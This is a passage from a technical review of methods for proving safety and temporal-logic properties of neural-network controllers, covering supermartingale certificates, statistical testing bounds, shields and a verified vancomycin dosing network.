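Each requirement in this comparison is to avoid or reach a region over a period of at most 40 seconds. For a general temporal formula, the verifier must also track the state of the formula's automaton. If the set of possible positions lies partly inside room A, the verifier has to split it into two sets, one in which the robot must next reach B and one in which it must still reach A. Each later ambiguity can split the sets again. The automaton can also be large, since a robot that may visit ten rooms in any order needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 automaton states to record which ones it has visited. Marzari and colleagues write that the product of system and automaton can be exponentially larger than the original system, which puts high-dimensional systems and long runs out of reach.

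Formulas without a deadline are harder to verify because a computation over a fixed number of steps, like a finite test run, cannot prove that something holds "always" or "infinitely often".

A proof about all future steps needs an additional argument. In the example with x' = 0.5x, the linear bounds with slope 0 never get tighter than [−1, 1], but they prove that x stays in that interval forever, because they show that any state in it leads to another state in it. Certificates turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. The slope-0 bounds cannot prove that x approaches 0. Interval arithmetic cannot even prove that x stays in [−1, 1], because its set is larger after the step than before.

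No algorithm can find such an argument, or a violation, in every case. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that it is undecidable whether a closed loop with a ReLU controller can reach a given set of states. This holds even if the controlled system is trivial and the network has a fixed number of layers and only three inputs and outputs. The proof shows that a network that takes its own output as input can simulate a two-counter machine, a simple computer that stores two whole numbers and can add 1, subtract 1 and test for zero. Such a machine can run any program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

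In the 2023 thesis *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan explained that existing methods could verify neural controllers over short horizons, but their approximation errors became too large on long tasks, such as driving a track with several turns. The thesis therefore divides a track into a few types of segment, trains a controller for each type, and verifies the segments separately. These proofs combine into a proof for the whole track if every state in which the car can leave one segment is among the starting states covered by the proof for the next. The errors then build up over one segment rather than the whole track.

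### Random and unknown systems

So far the system has been deterministic, with known equations. Suppose instead that x' = 0.5x + w, where w is a random disturbance drawn at every step from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. Because w is unbounded, the state after one step could be any real number, so a worst-case method cannot rule out any state.

A common remedy is to ignore very large disturbances and account for the probability that one occurs. If one ignores everything beyond 4.5 standard deviations, then |w| is at most 0.45, and x stays within [−1, 1]. The chance that any of 1,000 disturbances exceeds this limit is below 1 percent, so x stays within [−1, 1] for 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.99. With a limit of 3 standard deviations, the chance of exceeding it at least once is 93 percent, so the proof guarantees a probability of only about 0.07.

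People also make a system uncertain. In one problem from the 2026 comparison, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. The aircraft should stay safe whatever the pilot chooses, but the tools simplified the problem by fixing the pilot's behaviour. For one starting speed, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft is safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, and found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one. The verdict can also depend on details of the model. Three tools proved the requirement for a single pendulum whose controller acts every 0.05 seconds, but the same network violates the requirement under immrax's assumption that the controller acts continuously.

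Many policies are trained in a simulator that returns the next state but gives no equations a verifier could use. Bound propagation needs a formula for every operation between the current state and the next. One can train a second network to imitate the simulator and verify the closed loop of the two networks, but the proof then applies to the real system only if someone can bound the difference between it and the imitation. Marzari and colleagues list this mismatch among the open problems, along with the lack of standard benchmarks for multi-step verification. The annual closed-loop comparison partly meets the need for benchmarks, but all its problems have known equations and short runs.

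A camera poses the same difficulty, since no formula gives the image it will take in each state. Lin and colleagues considered an aircraft that has to stay on a runway while a network estimates its position and heading from camera images. They treated the image and the network together as a source of error, measured the errors on simulated images, and assumed the worst case within a bound that covers 99.68 percent of them. The aircraft provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds as long as the errors remain within that bound.

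The worst case may be far worse than what usually happens. Lin and colleagues also simulated a rover with an optimisation-based controller, using 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state. These runs missed many states from which the worst possible errors lead to a collision. Such collisions may be very rare if real errors are independent from moment to moment. But camera errors can persist, as when the classifier keeps mistaking a poster for the entrance to room A, and then the random runs make the controller look safer than it is.

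## Which guarantees can still be proved for a neural controller?

Testing requires the fewest assumptions. It needs no equations and no access to the network's weights, only a way to run the closed loop repeatedly under the conditions in which the controller will work. If a controller violated the formula with probability 1 percent, the chance of seeing no violation in 300 independent runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, and a higher violation probability would make it smaller. A test that requires 300 runs without a violation therefore has a chance below 5 percent of passing any given controller that fails more than 1 percent of the time. Statisticians call this a bound of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. A bound of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs without a violation.

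When some runs fail, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs n that is enough to estimate the violation probability to within ±ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off:

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

By this formula, estimating a rate to within ±0.01 at 95 percent confidence takes about 18,400 runs. The 100 runs per trained network in SpecRLBench guarantee only ±0.14, although sharper formulas give tighter bounds for rates near 0 or 1. The formula does not depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network, so a robot with a camera needs no more runs than a cart with a pole.

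The bound applies only to the conditions and the run length that the tests sampled. It is also an average over starting states, so a controller that always fails from 0.5 percent of them still has a 22 percent chance of passing 300 runs. Choosing among candidates also weakens the bound. If a team trains 100 networks that each fail 1 percent of the time, at least one of them will pass 300 runs with probability 0.993. To be 95 percent confident that whichever network it picks fails at most 1 percent of the time, the team needs 757 runs without a failure from each.

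### A function that proves what every run will do

Conclusions about runs longer than any test require a proof. For the system x′ = 0.5x, checking one step was enough to show that if x starts between −1 and 1, it stays there for ever. A barrier certificate generalises this argument. It is a function B that is at most 0 in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state, and no step leads from a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0. For x′ = 0.5x and the unsafe region |x| > 1, B(x) = x² − 1 works. When a tool tracks the set of reachable states instead, its bounds loosen as the run gets longer. A barrier certificate avoids this because the check covers only a single step from each state.

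With a disturbance w, so that x′ = 0.5x + w, and w normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, no such B exists, because w could carry the state anywhere. One can still bound the probability of trouble with a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is no greater than its present value. Suppose the system has to reach a goal region before it enters an unsafe one. A reach-avoid certificate is a function V with four properties, for some β > 1 and ε > 0:

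$$\begin{aligned}
V(x)&\ge 0 && \text{everywhere}\\
V(x)&\le 1 && \text{in every starting state}\\
V(x)&\ge \beta && \text{in every unsafe state}\\
\mathbb{E}[V(x')\mid x]&\le V(x)-\varepsilon && \text{outside the goal and the unsafe region.}
\end{aligned}$$

From every starting state, the system then reaches the goal without entering the unsafe region with probability at least 1 − 1/β. The proof follows each run until it enters the goal or the unsafe region, and stops it there. V starts at 1 or less, falls by at least ε per step on average and can't become negative, so every run stops with probability 1. The expected value of V when the run stops is at most 1. If the run stops in the unsafe region with probability q, this expected value is at least qβ, so q is at most 1/β.

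Suppose x starts between −0.5 and 0.5, the goal is |x| ≤ 0.2 and the unsafe region is |x| ≥ 1. Let V(x) = 4x². Its expected next value is x² + 0.04, so V falls by 3x² − 0.04 on average, which is at least 0.08 outside the goal. V is at most 1 at the start and at least 4 in the unsafe region, so the probability of reaching the goal without entering the unsafe region is at least 0.75. The bound depends on the choice of function, and 16x⁴, which also satisfies the conditions, gives 0.9375. The true probability is almost 1, since even from x = 0.5, entering the unsafe region in one step would take a disturbance of 7.5 standard deviations.

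The proof also depends on the model. If the disturbance had a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected value of 4x² would rise from 0.16 to 0.20 starting from x = 0.2, so the certificate would be invalid.

### One network proposes, a verifier objects

With several state variables, it is hard to guess a suitable V, so researchers train a neural network to represent it. The usual method is a loop:

1. Sample some states and train the network until it satisfies the inequalities at all of them.
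2. Have a verifier check the inequalities everywhere, for example by dividing the state space into small cells and bounding V and its expected next value in each.
3. If a cell fails, add a state from it to the samples as a counterexample and return to step 1.
4. If every cell passes, stop. The network is now a proof.

In the one-variable example, suppose the goal is smaller, |x| ≤ 0.1, and the learner proposes 4x² again. The verifier returns x = 0.11, where 4x² is 0.048 but its expected next value is 0.052. The learner then proposes 2|x|, which passes. Since 2|x| is only 2 at the edge of the unsafe region, it proves a probability of only 0.5. The counterexample ruled out 4x² but didn't show any fault in the controller. If the loop never ends, the controller may or may not be at fault.

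*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) reviews such loops. For discrete-time stochastic systems, existing methods are mostly limited to a few dimensions, because the verifier must divide up the state space and sometimes the possible disturbances. Some solvers also return false counterexamples, which prolong training.

Kong and colleagues instead build the verifier into the training. Their systems move in continuous time under continuous noise, dx = f(x, u) dt + g(x) dw, where the function f is the average motion under the control u and g scales the noise. The expected rate of change of V is then

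$$\mathcal{G}V(x)=\sum_i f_i\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}+\frac12\sum_{i,j}\big(gg^{\top}\big)_{ij}\,\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j},$$

and the fourth condition becomes 𝒢V < 0. Because of the second derivatives, V cannot be a ReLU network, which has kinks, so they give an example with smooth sigmoid neurons.

For each cell, the program computes guaranteed bounds on V and 𝒢V. The training loss is the sum of the worst violations these bounds allow, so when it reaches 0, every inequality is proved to hold in every cell. During training, the program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the inequalities by a wide margin. The controller affects the loss only through 𝒢V, so the same loss can train the controller and the certificate together.

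They did this for four systems and set the probability to be proved at 0.95, which means β = 20.

| System | State variables | Proved probability | Rate in simulation | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum that has to swing up | 2 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 3,944 | 5 minutes |
| Linear system with noise that grows with the state | 2 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1,681 | 6 minutes |
| Lorenz system, which is chaotic even without noise | 3 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 68,502 | 4 hours |
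| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft changing from hover to forward flight | 3 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 167,411 | 23 hours |

The time needed to find a certificate rises steeply with dimension. For a fixed controller and a family of systems of the second type, it was 14 seconds with two variables, 11 minutes with three, 71 minutes with four and 32 hours with five. An earlier method that verifies only after training ran out of memory at three variables, though it was faster on the pendulum.

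For larger systems, Kong and colleagues do not use cells. They train a network in the ordinary way, then adjust only its last layer until the inequalities hold at a million random states. This adjustment is a linear program, which took 94 seconds with ten variables. The result is a PAC guarantee about the certificate. With a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, the inequalities hold everywhere except on a set that makes up at most 0.013 percent of the domain. In ten dimensions, a cube 41 percent as wide as the domain in every direction has this volume, and every run might pass through it. The reported probability, above 0.9999, holds only if the inequalities are also true on that set.

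All these methods need formulas for f and g. They also cover only reach-avoid tasks.

### Certificates for every omega-regular objective

A patrol never reaches a final goal, so its certificate has to allow V to rise again. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, found the first certificate that covers all omega-regular objectives. They translate the formula into a deterministic Streett automaton, which is the mirror image of a Rabin automaton. It has pairs of state sets (A, B), and it accepts a run if, for every pair, the run visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often. For each pair, they look for a function V ≥ 0 on the product with

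$$\mathbb{E}[V(z')\mid z]\;\le\;\begin{cases}V(z)-\varepsilon & z\in A\setminus B\\ V(z)+M & z\in B\\ V(z) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where ε and M are positive constants. V works like a budget. Each visit to A costs at least ε on average, only visits to B can refill it, and it cannot go below 0. A run that visits A for ever must therefore visit B for ever too, with probability 1.

For the corridor patrol, let the set A contain all pairs of the product and the set B contain only (B, q₀), the pair in which the robot has just completed a round. V can be the expected number of steps until the next completed round. It is 0 at (B, q₀), 10/9 when the robot is one successful move away, 20/9 when it is two moves away, and so on up to 40/9 at four moves away. On average, V falls by exactly 1 per step, except from (B, q₀), where it rises by 3.44. The inequalities need to hold only on a set that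 the system cannot leave, called a supporting invariant. Here it consists of the five pairs a patrolling robot can visit.

Their program searches for the invariant, the controller's parameters and V at the same time. In one example, a single variable starts at 100 and follows x′ = κx + w, where w lies between −0.1 and 0.1. It must never fall below −1, and it must eventually stay between −1 and 1. Setting κ = 0.5 achieves this, and the certificate is V = x + 1 until the variable settles and 0 afterwards. The eleven test problems, such as keeping a room near a set temperature, took between 0.1 and 29 seconds. They are simple enough for linear functions. The method also needs an exact formula for the expected next value of V.

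These certificates prove only a probability of 1. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, extended the approach to probabilities below 1 with two functions on the product with an LDBA. The first, V_safe, starts at or below a negative number η and is at least 0 in every state from which the automaton can no longer accept. While it is negative, it falls by at least ε per step on average, and its changes in a single step all lie within an interval of length M. It then stays negative for ever with probability at least

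$$1-\exp\!\Big(\frac{8\,\eta\,\varepsilon}{M^2}\Big).$$

The second function proves that the run keeps returning to accepting states, but its conditions apply only while V_safe is negative. Both functions must use the same rule for when the automaton jumps.

The example is a random walk x that starts between 2 and 3. Each step adds a number drawn uniformly from [−2, 1], and a walk that goes above 100 stays where it is forever. The formula is "infinitely often x ≤ 0". With V_safe = 5x/16 − 9, η = −8, ε = 5/32 and M = 1, the formula holds with probability at least 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.99995. The true chance of ever passing 100 is below 10⁻⁶⁰. The program proved a lower bound of 0.9999 for this formula in 27 seconds and took between 0.35 and 172 seconds for the other formulas. All the tests used linear functions of one variable.

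A system can satisfy a formula with probability 1 and still have no certificate of the 2024 type. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin. The gambler can keep borrowing when in debt, but the coin is then slightly biased in the casino's favour. With probability 1, the gambler eventually falls into debt and stays there forever. A budget V that falls by at least ε per step can last at most V/ε steps on average, but the expected time to lose the first dollar is infinite, so no finite V exists.

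Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues closed this gap for systems with countably many states. They show that every omega-regular objective splits into simpler tasks of reaching certain regions with probability 1 and staying safe with some probability. For the first kind of task, earlier work had already found certificates that always exist when the property holds. The combined certificates always exist if the satisfaction probability is 1, and otherwise they can prove a bound arbitrarily close to the true probability. The splitting also works for continuous states, but the existence result does not, so it does not cover a robot with real-valued positions. The result also does not help a program find a certificate.

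### When the value function is the proof

Reinforcement learning already trains a function over the states of the product, the value function. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that, with a suitable reward, it contains a Streett certificate. Suppose the reward is 1 in each state of a set U and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor γ below 1. Outside U, the value of a state is V(z) = γ E[V(z′)], so the expected next value is larger than the present one by

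$$\mathbb{E}[V(z')]-V(z)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,V(z).$$

No value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so W = 1/(1 − γ) − V is never negative, and it falls on average until the run reaches U. For a Streett pair (A, B), U has to contain B and all states from which the run will never visit A or B again. W is a certificate if, under the policy, the run starts in an invariant and stays there, the run reaches U with probability 1 from every state in the invariant, and a single bound H limits the expected time to reach U from all states in A outside B.

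For an LDBA, the formula requires accepting states to occur infinitely often, and U is the set of accepting states. The reward is then the fixed-reward scheme, which can rank policies in the wrong order but works for checking one finished policy. The table gives the values for the patrol policy in the corridor with γ = 0.99.

| Pair | Expected steps to the next completed round | Value V | W = 100 − V |
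|---|---|---|---|
| (B, q₀) | 4.44 | 22.90 | 77.10 |
| (H, q₂) | 1.11 | 22.65 | 77.35 |
| (A, q₂) | 2.22 | 22.40 | 77.60 |
| (H, q₁) | 3.33 | 22.15 | 77.85 |
| (B, q₁) | 4.44 | 21.90 | 78.10 |

From the last four pairs, W decreases by at least 0.22 per step on average. From (B, q₀) it is allowed to rise, and it rises by 0.78. If the floor in room A is wet, so that the robot sometimes slides into the stairwell, the invariant has to include the stairwell. The value there is 0 and W stays at 100 forever, so the check fails. It correctly fails, because the robot is certain to fall into the stairwell eventually.

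The set U is harder to determine for a general Streett pair, because it depends on what the policy will never do again. Abate and colleagues therefore give a second design that needs only the formula. The reward is a positive number r_B in B and a penalty −r_A in the rest of A, and the discount factor γ applies only in these states, as in eventual discounting. The policy must visit A at most H times on average before its next visit to B, and the rewards must satisfy

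$$\frac{r_B}{r_A}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{1}{\gamma^{H+1}}-1\Big).$$

With γ = 0.99, the ratio must be at least 8.4 for H = 7 and at least 176 for H = 100. The undiscounted steps may also cause trouble in learning, but how much is an open question.

The result can be used without verifying the assumptions about H, because the inequalities can be checked directly on W. If they hold, W is a proof however it was obtained. A learned value function can therefore serve as the proof if it is accurate enough. In the corridor, it is accurate enough if every value is within 0.11 of the true one, or about half a percent. The margin shrinks when rewards are rare. In general, the theorem guarantees a decrease of only (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹ per step. For γ = 0.999 and H = 1,000, this is less than 0.0004, while the values can be as large as 1,000. A network would have to represent differences this small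 correctly at every state of the invariant.

The experiments avoid this difficulty. On a slippery grid of 400 cells, Abate and colleagues tested eight formulas, each with one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not. They computed the value functions exactly by solving linear equations. Both reward designs gave valid certificates for all eight satisfying policies and invalid ones for the others, whose satisfaction probabilities ranged from 0.02 to 0.83. The grid is small enough for the model checker PRISM to confirm these probabilities, so the experiment tests the theorem but not the method's usefulness for large systems. Abate and colleagues leave value functions learned from samples or represented by networks to future work. The check also requires the invariant and the expected next value of W at every state in it, so someone has to know the transition probabilities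 even if the learner did not.

### Guarding an unproved network

Even when nobody can prove anything about a network, another program, called a shield, can check its actions before they take effect. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) developed RECREG, a shielding method for safety formulas, whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. It trains two policies on the product, a task policy that collects reward and a backup policy that only tries to avoid violations. Before each step t, the shield estimates the probability of an eventual violation if the robot takes the proposed action now and follows the backup policy from then on. If this risk is below a limit εₜ, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the backup policy for this step.

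The limits come from a total risk budget ε, for example εₜ = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), which adds up to ε over an unlimited run. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.03 at the first step and 0.000003 at the hundredth, so the shield soon permits only actions with almost no risk. Goodall and Belardinelli state that if the backup policy's risk from the start is below ε, the shielded robot violates the formula with probability at most ε, whatever the task policy does. This seems too optimistic, because the backup policy's risk comes on top of the budget. Suppose ε = 0.05 and every action in the first step causes a violation with probability 0.04. If the shield then allows an action with a risk of 0.039 in the second step, the total risk is about 0.077. A bound that adds the backup policy's starting risk to the budget would be correct.

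RECREG has three modes, which differ in what they need to know about the system:

- In the exact mode, the designer supplies the transition probabilities, and the guarantee holds from the first step of training.
- In the model-based mode, the program estimates the probabilities from data. The guarantee holds once it has visited every state and action often enough. For 100 states, four actions, a horizon of ten steps and a tolerance of 0.01, this is on the order of a billion visits to each.
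- In the model-free mode, the program learns the risks directly with Q-learning, and the guarantee holds only in the limit.

The theorems for the last two modes assume that the risk of any action that is too risky exceeds the limit within a known number of steps. If a robot stays on a dock where it falls with probability 10⁻⁶ per step, it is certain to fall eventually, but a shield with a risk limit of 0.05 would need a horizon of more than 51,000 steps to detect the danger.

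In exact mode, RECREG satisfied the formula on four small tasks with probabilities of 0.951, 1.000, 0.997 and 0.997, against thresholds of 0.96, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99. The one shortfall is within the reported error of 0.009. RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks than ProbShield, an earlier shield that also uses the environment's transition probabilities. Goodall and Belardinelli also combined RECREG with DreamerV3, which learns a neural model of its environment, and tested it on the video game Seaquest. One formula required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG scored higher than the competing methods with few violations, but it estimates risk from simulated runs in the learned model, so the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy.

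A certificate can also serve as a monitor while the system runs. In the one-variable example with V = 16x⁴ and β = 16, the chance of entering the unsafe region before the goal is at most V(x)/16 from any state x. This bound is 0.06 at x = 0.5 and 0.41 at x = 0.8, so a monitor can call a human or a backup controller when it gets too high. The certificate can also help detect a wrong model, because if V rises on average over recorded steps outside the goal, the disturbance must be larger than assumed in the proof.

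Some monitors also correct the action. For the system x′ = x + u with the safe region |x| ≤ 1, a filter can replace the network's action u with the nearest one that keeps |x + u| ≤ 1. At x = 0.9, it reduces a proposed action of 0.3 to 0.1. The filter needs a model of how actions change the state. If the model may be wrong by up to d per step, the filter has to keep |x + u| ≤ 1 − d.

For some systems, a person can work out a range of safe actions, called an envelope, and prove by hand that staying within it is enough to keep the system safe. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its blood concentration gets too high. Every 12 hours, the network takes in the concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose. It has two layers,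 with 128 and 64 neurons, and it learned without reinforcement learning, from simulated patients whose doses followed a fixed rule.

The proof uses a standard model that treats the body as a single container. The body absorbs the drug at rate kₐ and eliminates it at rate kₑ. After a dose D, the concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The peak adds

$$\frac{D}{V_d}\,e^{-k_e t^*},\qquad t^*=\frac{\ln(k_a/k_e)}{k_a-k_e},$$

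where V_d is the volume of the container. A dose is inside the envelope if its peak, added to the present concentration c, stays at or below the limit. For example, let kₐ be 1 and kₑ 0.1 per hour, V_d 50 litres, the limit 20 milligrams per litre and c = 14. The peak comes after 2.6 hours, and the largest safe dose is 387 milligrams.

If each dose is inside the envelope and doses are at least t* apart, the concentration never exceeds the limit. By the time of a new dose, all earlier ones are past their peaks, so their total can only fall, and the new dose fits within the gap between that total and the limit. Sirman and colleagues checked this induction in Rocq, a program that verifies every step of a written proof. Their theorem counts only the doses the controller gives, not any drug in the blood before the first dose. The same argument covers that drug as long as the network reads the total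 concentration.

The network still has to stay inside the envelope. Since the peak is proportional to the dose, this is a linear condition on a single output, and the verifier Marabou proved it for all permitted inputs. The Rocq proof assumes this result, so an error in Marabou would go unnoticed. If a rule capped doses at the safe maximum, the network itself would need no proof. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network's doses treat an infection.

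The proof holds for any values of kₐ, kₑ and V_d, but the check of the network uses one patient's values. If that patient's V_d were 40 litres instead of 50, the dose of 387 milligrams would raise the concentration from 14 to 21.5, above the limit.
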